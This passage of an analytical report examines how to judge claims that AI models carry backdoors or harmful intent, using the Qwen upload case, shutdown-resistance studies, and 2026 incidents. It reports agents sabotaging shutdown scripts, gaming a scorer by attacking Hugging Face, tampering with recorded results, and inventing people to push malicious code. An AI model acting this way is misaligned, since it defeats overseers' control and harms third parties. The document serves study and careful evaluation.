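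Cohere put first the detail that the model wrote that it would use no tools and then used one, which can look like lying. A hidden mechanism might well bypass the visible reasoning, but so might a stray command from training, since neither would arise from the model's plan for the task. Written reasoning is in any case an unreliable guide to what a model will do. Cornelißen relays from The Register that the model also referred, in the same reasoning, to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. This makes an accident slightly more likely, because the model appears to have lost track of the actual conversation, and a model in that state could easily carry on with some other task from its training.

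The addresses in the later experiments also fit the residue explanation better. Cornelißen reports that by 27 October critics had found Amazon and Microsoft hosts, as well as placeholders, among 64 generated addresses. The addresses in Check Point's replays were just as scattered. The address for access keys, which Cohere found often, is common to cloud servers in general. A request to it stays within the cloud provider's systems and delivers nothing to Alibaba, so the model could steal keys this way only by then sending them somewhere else. Still, Cornelißen reports that Alibaba hosts were the most frequent among the destinations the model made up itself. This suggests that Alibaba's systems influenced the training, which both explanations predict.

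Together the observations favour residue, but they are not independent, because a saboteur who built a connection test that rarely fires would produce both the dummy content and the rarity. Someone who already thought such a design likely would have little reason to change their mind, though nothing observed requires that explanation.

### Cohere's interest

CNA reports that Cohere sells its models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider, in competition with free models such as Qwen. Its post promotes its security practices and, according to Cornelißen, calls on governments to set requirements for where models come from. Cohere has also announced plans to acquire AISLE, the security company whose researcher planted backdoors in open-weight models. The timing was also favourable to Cohere, because a week earlier the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian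 agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to the Indian Express.

None of this makes the trace false. Cohere published the raw tokens, reported the normal rerun and the low rate, and said it could not tell whether the behavior was accidental or designed. A company trying to smear a rival would have left some of that out. Cohere's interest probably shows more in what it didn't publish. Franzen points out that there are no equivalent results for Llama, gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi or Cohere's own models, so nobody can say whether Qwen behaves differently from the others. Cohere was well placed to test at least its own models.

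Alibaba has a larger interest in the outcome and could do more to settle it. By 27 October it had made no public statement and had not answered requests from VentureBeat and The Register. Its silence is weak evidence, because a company might keep quiet if it had something to hide, if its engineers were still looking for the cause, or if its lawyers had advised it to say nothing.

### Evidence that would decide it

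Alibaba's training environments would be the most direct source of evidence. If records from before October contain the same bucket name and test string, in exercises that required uploading a file, the residue explanation is almost certainly correct. The command's origin would still need explaining if the environments contain nothing similar. Outsiders would want to see dated files, since Alibaba has an obvious reason to offer an innocent explanation and could quickly write a suitable exercise after the fact.

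Because the weights are public, some of the work doesn't need Alibaba's help. Anyone can feed the recorded tokens back into the model and calculate the probability it assigned to each one. This would show where the run departed from the model's usual behavior, and whether it did so gradually, through several unlikely words, or in one step. It would not show why, but testers could use it to decide which part of the text to vary.

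They could then look for a stable trigger in fresh runs. If one led to the same working address every time, planting would become a much better explanation than the alternatives. Other models need the same tests, in the same sandbox and with the same task. The comparison would need many calls, since even 300,000 without an upload would only show that another model's rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, which is no lower than the limit Cohere gives for Qwen.

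Testers could also bait a sandbox with invented passwords and customer files, connect it to a simulated internet that accepts uploads, and see what the model sends after a first test string gets through. If the connection-test theory is right, the model should then send the valuable data. The theory would lose its main support if the model sent only "test" and went back to its detection rule.

Logs from real deployments may already provide some of the answer. A model with millions of downloads should have made the same kind of request elsewhere if the rate is anything like Cohere's, and any company that logs blocked connections can search for it. Cohere noticed the attempt only because it looked at such logs.

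Alibaba Cloud's records could show whether anyone held the bucket on 23 October, the day of the test, and what was in it. If the bucket belonged to the team that trained Qwen and held thousands of identical test files, that would point to a leftover from training. It would be very hard to find an innocent explanation if the bucket was in someone else's name and held files from strangers' computers.

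## Evidence of what the makers or the model intended

Most evidence of intent lies outside a model's weights. This is true of the records that could settle the Qwen case, such as Alibaba's training environments and the ownership of the storage bucket. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, but the final numbers don't show why anyone chose the training examples. A developer who wanted bad code for Tibetan clients and one who carelessly trained on hostile text could end up with very similar weights.

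### Records that could show a maker's intent

Training data is the closest thing a model has to readable source code. Anyone who read the 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments would have seen the same phrase followed by gibberish repeatedly. A batch of documents that paired a rare phrase with one exploitable flaw would be far more incriminating, since ordinary text collection is very unlikely to produce it. But the documents wouldn't show who wrote them or whether the developer knew about them.

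If a change log shows which account added a batch of examples, or who last edited the weights, an investigator can connect the behaviour to somebody's action, provided that nobody else could use the account or rewrite the log. A developer's valid digital signature on a backdoored file shows that whoever uploaded the copy didn't alter it, but it doesn't show what the developer meant to do, or even whether the developer knew what was in the file.

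To establish purpose, an investigator needs evidence of what people said or planned. An internal message ordering the poisoned examples would be close to conclusive if it were genuine. Former employees can testify that such an order was given, but they may have a grudge, so their testimony is stronger when it matches a log they couldn't have written. A backdoor that sends data somewhere needs a recipient, and a server that sorts files from strangers' computers shows that somebody planned to use them. A backdoor that only weakens code needs no such server, but its owner must at some point exploit the flaws, which may show up in the victims' logs.

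### The xz Utils backdoor

Records of this kind provided most of the evidence of intent in a well-known software case. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in it that responded to hidden commands sent at the start of a remote login. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces it to a contributor called Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years doing diligent, useful work on the project.

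The code was good evidence of deliberate planting because somebody had carefully hidden it and it served only the person who knew the commands. The account's history was further evidence. According to BTW Media, Jia Tan's first patch, in October 2021, was harmless. Securelist describes how three online identities, including Jia Tan's, pressured the project's founder, Lasse Collin, to hand it over in summer 2022. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone else's approval.

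The developer might still have been innocent, since an intruder could have taken over the account. Freund, quoted in TechYes' *Xz utils linux backdoor attempt*, judged this less likely because the suspicious activity had gone on for several weeks and the account's holder had discussed related "fixes" on various mailing lists. An intruder would have had to keep up the impersonation all that time without the real developer noticing.

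The Jia Tan account's history and the backdoor's code would each have been much weaker evidence alone. Before anyone found the backdoor, the history looked like that of an ideal volunteer. The code alone couldn't have ruled out that someone had stolen the account. A valid signature would have been no protection, because Jia Tan had the authority to publish releases.

BTW Media points out that Cox's timeline doesn't prove that all the online identities belonged to the same person or organisation, and that the first patch doesn't establish who was behind the Jia Tan account. So investigators could be confident that someone had planted the backdoor without knowing who. With Chinese models, everybody knows which company released the model, but there is no evidence that anyone planted anything, and having a known suspect can make that gap easy to overlook.

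### What the public evidence shows about released models

Officials fear that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors that send out users' information. In July 2026, Semafor wrote that this fear had "never been established with any solid evidence". Semgrep made a similar assessment that month of widely used open models in general.

Later findings have added to the suspicion but have not provided evidence of intent. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported in October that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Telling the model that the application was for a US defence contractor made the code 19% more likely to be hackable. Comparing two named clients is better than comparing a named client with an unspecified one, but accidental associations in the training data could still produce this difference in behaviour.

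The Qwen upload attempt looked more like a backdoor, at least at first. By November, however, Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, wrote that follow-up research suggested such contacts with Alibaba's servers were likely accidental. (Alex Colville is an analyst at ASPI, an Australian think tank.)

The House Homeland Security Committee's November report makes a claim about a different intent. It describes the release of open-weight models as "a deliberate PRC [People's Republic of China] strategy to expand global dependence". A government can want foreign companies to depend on its country's models without anyone planting a backdoor in them. The two aims partly conflict, because the discovery of one backdoor would drive many of those companies away. The report also has a classified annex, which the public can't assess.

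The lack of evidence for a backdoor is somewhat reassuring, because millions of people have downloaded these models and any security company that proved a backdoor would become famous. But a well-hidden trigger could escape all of them, and the records that would reveal it are mostly private. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the Chinese authorities, but not to the public. The US has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. Labs would therefore publish much the same documents whether or not they had something to hide, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

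### What intent could mean for a model

After the Qwen test, Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation", according to IBTimes UK. This is hard partly because "intention" and "motivation" have no agreed meaning when applied to a language model.

Under one usable definition, a model intends a result if treating that result as its goal predicts what it will do when the situation changes. Such a model should look for another route to the result if somebody blocks the usual one, and should stop trying once it has the result. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has any inner experience.

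This definition also separates harm as a goal from harm as a means. Suppose an agent breaks into a computer to find the answers to an exam. It intends the break-in in the sense that it chose and planned it. But if somebody gave the agent the answers first, it should leave the computer alone, whereas an agent that wanted to harm the computer's owner would break in anyway. An investigator can't distinguish these two agents from a recording of the original break-in, and has to change the situation to see whether the agent still breaks in.

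### The criticism of research on scheming

Most claims that models already have harmful goals come from research on scheming, which means a model covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not want it to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace began one of those projects hoping it would succeed, but when he documented and counted his chimp's signs, he found that the trainers had been cueing the animal without realising it.

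Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI think the evidence for scheming depends too heavily on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit and tricked him into solving a test designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

Other studies lacked a control that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told it to. This shows that models can hide what they know, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and those may just have been bad moves.

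The prompts can also lead the model. In one blackmail experiment, the fictional scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The result shows that the model can write blackmail when a story leads there, but it is little evidence of how often the model would do so elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with harmless content. If a model also wavers between an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better, its wavering between a task and an order to shut down may not need a sinister explanation.

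They also object to describing a model as "pretending" or "willing" without evidence that justifies the word, and they compare models to actors. An actor playing a gangster reveals little about what he himself wants. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one performance, though the comparison has limits once a model controls real tools, because its actions can then do real harm, unlike an actor's on stage.

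This criticism doesn't show that models can't scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. A common reply to such criticism is that harmful conduct matters whatever the motive, and for safeguards that is right. A company whose files an agent has deleted has lost them either way, and whether to restrict the agent depends on how often it deletes files and under what conditions. But the motive matters when choosing a remedy, because a clearer instruction should help a model that misunderstood its task and may do nothing about a model with a hostile goal.

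### Shutdown resistance and clearer instructions

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this difference to test a claim about motive. The research group Palisade had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which many readers took as a sign of a drive to survive. In Palisade's experiment, a model runs a command to fetch each maths problem. Partway through, a notice warns that running the command again will shut down the machine, so the model can't both allow the shutdown and finish the problems.

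The DeepMind team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions:

| What the model was told | Share of runs in which it obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
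| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The team counted a run as a failure unless the model immediately ran the command. Failures therefore included attempts to submit the answers early or save them, so the 7% does not mean that the model committed sabotage in the other 93% of runs. Still, in some runs the model tried to disable or rename the shutdown script even after being told to comply.

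If the model had a strong drive to survive, it should have resisted when threatened with deletion, and it should have mattered little whether the maths was finished. If it was trying to complete the user's task, it should have resisted only when the shutdown would prevent that and its instructions left the priority unclear. The results fit the second explanation in every row. The model never disobeyed the clarified instructions in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of disobedience under them is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the same instructions, in 500 runs each.

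The DeepMind team did not claim that it had ruled out a mild preference for survival or that its instructions would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified prompts had reduced the resistance but not ended it, and they worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them in its own environment.

Critics objected that almost any task is easier for a machine that stays switched on, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way safety researchers worry about. They added that nobody can write a special instruction for every such situation in advance. This is a good argument that the behaviour is dangerous, but a weaker one about motive, because the user supplied the goal in this experiment.

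Palisade later extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Its *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several of them, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes actively subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that usually come from an application's designer. The behavior is therefore real and widespread, but a robust survival drive would hardly vary so much with where an instruction appears.

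A more recent experiment is harder to explain by pressure in the prompt. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a peer with which it had a positive history, according to Fortune (2026). One of the researchers told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of the model's tasks or goals. The rate is far too high for chance, but the goal behind the behavior is less clear. A model could have learned loyalty to a colleague from human stories, without any particular concern for AI systems. Replacing the peer with an ordinary program that had been equally helpful would help test this, by showing whether the model protects that too.

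### Two incidents in July 2026

In the first incident, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

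Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they tried to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They looked for information about the scorer at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The analysts classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as interested in helping peers. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

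The agents' conduct supports this account better than the counts do. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, this was false, and the agents could have passed just by submitting answers they already had. Their elaborate efforts make sense only as the pursuit of a good score under a mistaken belief. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up no connection to the agents' tasks. (The general decline in activity is weaker evidence, because a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time.)

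These agents were not innocent in any ordinary sense, since many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and ethical doubts rarely stopped them. But they seem to have harmed Hugging Face as a means to another end, and nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone planted the behaviour. Some of the behaviour may have come from ordinary training, since an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with others in certain cases.

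UK AISI also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

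Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures shouldn't be read as the models' general rates of misconduct, because the actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used instructions that an earlier one had left online.

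According to AISI, the agents did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to stay away from real people. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), clearer instruction might have "prevented the observed behaviours". The institute could test this the way DeepMind tested a similar hypothesis, by repeating the runs with explicit limits and simulated people.

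It is also uncertain what the agents believed. According to Schneier on Security, they seemed at one point to recognise that they were dealing with the "real GitHub", the site that hosts much of the world's public software. But the technical report, in a passage Willison quotes, leaves it unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. An agent that took them for characters in an exercise would not have thought it was deceiving anyone, though the maintainer would have been just as badly off.

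AISI describes the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new" and thinks that this alone deserves attention. It is right, even if Summerfield and colleagues are also right about motives. An agent that persistently pursues a hard task can end up using false identities to slip malicious code into a public project, so such conduct isn't strong evidence of a planted backdoor, wherever the model comes from. The models in both incidents came from American companies, and nobody has alleged a planted backdoor. If a Chinese model had behaved this way, many people would surely have taken it as proof of one.

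### Reasoning traces as evidence

Much of what investigators believe about motives in these cases comes from reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. It is disputed whether a trace records the model's actual thoughts, even when it looks like a transcript of them.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that plant a cause and check whether the trace mentions it. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, which often made them switch to the hinted answer. By Summerfield and colleagues' account, the traces acknowledged the hint in only 20% to 30% of these cases. (Elsewhere in the same paper they give this as the share of traces that failed to mention it, which appears to be a slip.)

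A trace that contains no bad motive is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose that a model's traces mention a motive in a quarter of the cases where it affects the model's actions, and never mention it otherwise. A silent trace is then 0.75 times as likely if the motive is present as if it is absent. An investigator who began with a 10% suspicion should lower it only to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 7.7\%$$

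The figure for hints may not apply to motives, because a model that needs many steps to plan a crime probably has to write down more of its reasoning than a model that is copying an answer.

An incriminating trace is stronger evidence, but it must be read carefully. In the shutdown experiment, the DeepMind team used another copy of Gemini to classify the traces from runs in which the model hadn't complied immediately. In 33% of these traces from runs without a prior shutdown warning, the model wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge. Among the failures that followed a warning, the share was 89%. A model that disables a script because it thinks doing so is the challenge has a different motive from one that wants to stay alive, even if both write that they must avoid being shut down.

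Training can also make a model's reasoning trace less reliable as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues describe research in which monitoring a model's reasoning to prevent cheating seemed to teach it to leave its intentions out of the trace. An investigator who finds no sign of malicious intent in a trace would therefore want to know whether the developer rewarded such traces, which outsiders usually can't find out.

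Encouragingly, many agents in the Hugging Face transcripts wrote quite openly about their cheating. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The record of what the agents did may be less reliable than the record of what they thought, because in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had tampered with the recorded results of their commands. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the researchers can't rule out subtler cases. Yet the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they were thinking about an automated scorer and not about human readers.

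The investigators found few signs that agents were trying to hide from humans, and only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. These negative findings deserve less confidence. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out deliberate deception by their AI analysts.

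Traces can also fail to predict what a model does, as in the Qwen case, so they are probably most useful as a source of hypotheses. The DeepMind team read Gemini's traces as showing worry about its unfinished task, then changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown to see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. The experiment would have supported the team's explanation even if nobody trusted the traces. A comparable test for the Hugging Face attack would give the agents the scorer's code at the start and count how many still joined the attack.

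Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test because they could not query the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents. Their investigation also did not cover the origin of the behaviour in training. METR has since asked that outside experts be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. By then METR had recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including fabricated results and escapes from test environments.

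## How findings should be worded

In March 2019, a British oversight board reported that Chinese equipment in the country's phone networks had serious security defects. In the same report, the government's cyber security agency judged that the Chinese state had not caused them. The board stated both views without using either to exaggerate or play down the other, and AI evaluators can do the same.

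The equipment came from the telecoms company Huawei. Since 2010, the company had owned a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearances examined Huawei's products for weaknesses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with the centre for the government. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the centre's oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was his deputy.

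According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to network operators. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same security library. A later release had six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

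The board described "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence". Two paragraphs later, it reported that the NCSC "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference".

Another team with the same access could check the counts of flaws and copied files. The view on state interference is attributed to a named agency, the NCSC, and the word "believe" marks it as a judgement. It covers only "the defects identified", not any the centre failed to find. The NCSC's reason was that the findings concerned basic engineering competence, and it noted that a range of attackers could exploit the resulting weaknesses. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" about the long-term risks. It based this conclusion on the defects, so it didn't have to settle who was to blame first.

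One finding did concern possible intent. Huawei told its programmers to use memory-handling functions that check sizes, which prevents a common kind of flaw. In some of the base station's code, however, a line redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one, and anyone skimming the program would have seen only the safe name. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". This wording kept the claim uncertain and specified what the developers might have been hiding. A hostile writer could have written "Huawei deliberately concealed vulnerabilities" instead, which would have made readers think of spies.

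The report is less clear about how sure the NCSC was. A reader can't tell whether the agency thought state interference was somewhat unlikely or nearly impossible, or how much its view depended on information from outside the centre.

### Evidence, judgement and confidence

American intelligence agencies have a rule for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Congress demanded better standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The first version followed in 2007, and the Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

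ICD 203 requires analysts to distinguish their information from their assumptions and judgements. An assumption is something they suppose to frame or support an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion they draw from the information and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They must also assess plausible rival explanations and, where appropriate, name findings that would change their judgements.

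For likelihood, the directive gives each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the analyst's grounds are for judging how likely an event is. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can give a roughly even chance of heads with high confidence. Someone who knows only that the coin exists might give the same estimate with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their mind. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers can confuse the two. For example, a hurried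 reader of "We have high confidence that sabotage is unlikely" may remember "high" and "sabotage".

The scale doesn't suit rare events very well. In the earlier base-rate example, a scanner's alarm raised the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 4%. The official term for 4% is "almost no chance", which is accurate but doesn't show that the probability rose 43-fold. There is no term for 0.1%, because the scale stops at 1%. Evaluators who write about backdoors should therefore give the numbers, or at least the reasoning behind them, as well as the scale's terms.

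Take Booz Allen's finding that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US government agency. An outside analyst who followed ICD 203 might write it up like this (the judgement is only an example):

> In trials in May 2026, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was about 130% higher when the prompt said the client was a US agency than when it did not specify a client. We assume that the scoring was equally accurate for both. It is unlikely that anybody trained the model to produce this difference, because associations in ordinary training text could also cause it. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have no training records and no figures for other countries' agencies. We would change our view if the model put the same exploitable flaw into most programs for US agencies and into hardly any others.

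When a finding states its measurement, assumption and verdict separately, a critic can dispute one at a time, for example by accepting the measurement but not the assumption about scoring. A critic can't do this with a sentence like "Chinese model sabotages American code", which makes all three look like a single fact.

Evaluators can word their findings too cautiously. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An evaluator who has good reason to think one explanation is more likely than another should say so.

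### What testers and headlines claimed

In its announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek tests, NIST kept its main security finding close to the data, naming the models, the behaviour and the comparison group, though not the underlying rates. Howard Lutnick went much further in the same document, writing that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three models from one company, and "foreign AI" also covers French and Canadian models, such as Cohere's. Lutnick's remark that the weakness "isn't just technical" hints at a purpose, which the tests had not measured. The data would have supported a warning against letting agents built on those three models read text from strangers.

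Booz Allen acknowledges in its report that it saw no backdoors and has no proof of intent, but its press release describes the models' code as "obfuscated." That word implies a motive without stating one the firm would have to defend. "Produced vulnerable code that standard scanners missed" would have reported the finding without implying a motive.

Cohere was more careful and, according to The Vanguard USA, left open whether Qwen's upload attempt was accidental or deliberate. But when a company gives two explanations without saying how likely each is, many readers will assume they are about equally likely. Cohere could have published a rough judgement of the likelihoods and stated its low confidence separately.

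The headlines were more misleading than the announcement. CNA ran a Reuters report under the headline *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. "Secretly" implies that the model meant to hide what it was doing, but the report states that Cohere couldn't determine whether the behaviour was deliberate. IBTimes UK also used "secretly" and added "in Shock Test", although its article calls the test routine. The upload command was in the log that Cohere read, and the sceptic in the UA.News report found no confirmation of deliberate concealment. The mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its action is worth reporting, and a headline can do so with "after writing that it would use no tools" instead of "secretly".

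The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* puts "secretly" in quotation marks and raises the question of whether the cause was a security risk or a training bug. This is better, though the quotation marks don't show who is supposed to have used the word, and a training bug can itself be a security risk. CNA's headline does have one merit, in that it calls Cohere a rival.

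Short headlines can be accurate. In the nine-word headline *UK Officials Find Serious Security Flaws in Huawei Equipment*, Corbett (2019) conveys how serious the problem is, where it is and who found it, without implying a motive.

### Sentences that findings can support

The figures in these examples are invented. The sentences in the middle column describe what the testers did and saw. Each sentence in the right column adds a cause or motive that the test didn't measure, or treats a limited search as complete.

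| Finding | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| High attack success rate | "With these tools and the best of 20 public attacks, the agent followed the attacker's instructions in 60% of trials." | "The model has a backdoor that lets attackers take control." |
| Difference between personas | "The model wrote vulnerable code in 30% of tasks for client A and 20% for client B, a larger gap than we would expect by chance." | "The developer built the model to target client A." |
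| Scanner alarm | "The scanner found a phrase that makes the model give one reply to every question. We do not know whether anyone planted it." | "The scanner caught a sabotaged model." |
| Clean scan | "The scanner found no fixed-text trigger in this version. It finds about 90% of planted triggers of that kind." | "The model is free of backdoors." |
| Rare unexplained action | "In one of about 100,000 calls, the model tried to send a test string to an outside server. We do not know the cause." | "The model secretly sends users' data to its maker." |

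The sentences on the right could still be true. A model that hijackers easily control might also have a backdoor, and a developer might be targeting client A. Testers who believe either claim should state it as a separate judgement and give their reasons beyond the measured vulnerability.

### "No evidence of a backdoor"

Four days after the British report came out, Huawei (2019) published a response in which its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report "confirms that so-called 'backdoors' in Huawei technology do not exist". The NCSC had written only that it didn't believe the Chinese state was behind the defects found so far. Huawei presented this judgement about the cause of known defects as confirmation that its products contained no backdoors at all.

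The guarantee was especially bold because the centre couldn't confirm that it had examined the right code. Programmers write source code, which a build process turns into the files that run on the equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei's build process was too disorderly to show that the files in British networks were built from the source code the centre had examined. If somebody had added a backdoor during the build, reading the source code would not have revealed it.

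"No evidence of a backdoor" is true of any model that nobody has examined. How much it should reassure anyone depends on *d*, the probability that the search would have found a backdoor if there had been one. If the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing changes the odds of a backdoor by

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - d)$$

Suppose the probability of a backdoor was 1% before the search. If nobody searched, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 1%. A search that would have found one backdoor in five lowers it to 0.8%, and one that would have found 99 in 100 lowers it to about 0.01%. The phrase "evidence of no backdoor" seems fair only in the last case, and only for the kinds of backdoor for which someone has measured *d*.

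The phrase "we found no evidence of a backdoor" needs a description of the search. Testers could instead write, "We scanned the published weights for fixed replies to fixed phrases, using a method that flagged 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors of that kind, and it flagged nothing". This wording is clumsier, but it lets readers judge how strong the evidence is. Journalists can get the same information by asking what the testers searched for and how often their method finds it.

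### What a report has to state

Outsiders can't judge a finding about a model unless the evaluators publish at least the following:

- The exact version of the model. For downloaded weights this should include a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, so that others can check they have the same file. Huawei's build problems show what happens without such a link between the product under test and the product in use.
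- What access the testers had. They might have used the weights, the developer's own service or another company's copy, with or without training data, and each rules out different causes.
- The harness, including standing instructions, tools, permissions and any filters. For an agent, the report should also state whether it could reach the internet.
- The number of trials and the number of different tasks among them, with a margin of error. Refusals and failed runs belong in the count as well.
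- The controls, such as placebo phrases, matched clients, other models or clean models for a scanner. Testers should list every condition they tried, because a striking result means less if it is the best of 120.
- The rival explanations, with the reason for preferring one of them or the admission that the test can't separate them.
- Who paid for the work, and who would gain from the result. An interest doesn't disqualify a tester if others can check the work. Huawei owned the Banbury centre, so the board had Ernst & Young audit the centre's independence every year, and the audit for 2018 had one finding, which the auditors rated low.
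- The developer's reply, and how much chance it had to give one.

A report should include the developer's response, or say that none was available yet. Reuters wrote that Alibaba was "not immediately available for comment outside regular business hours", as CNA and IBTimes UK both reported. This wording is honest because it shows readers that they should infer nothing from the first day's silence. A developer's reply can also improve the findings, because its engineers may recognise a test string or a server name. The Huawei oversight board went further than most evaluators could, because it agreed its report unanimously with Huawei's own representative present. That made its criticism of Huawei's engineering much harder to dismiss as foreign hostility.

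Some details have to stay private because publishing a working attack or a live trigger could help criminals, or because a government may need to protect a source. Writers can still say that they are withholding evidence and describe what kind it is.

### Banning a model without proof of sabotage

A government can stop using a model without proving that somebody planted a backdoor in it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed the order on 24 July 2026, and the department made it public on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

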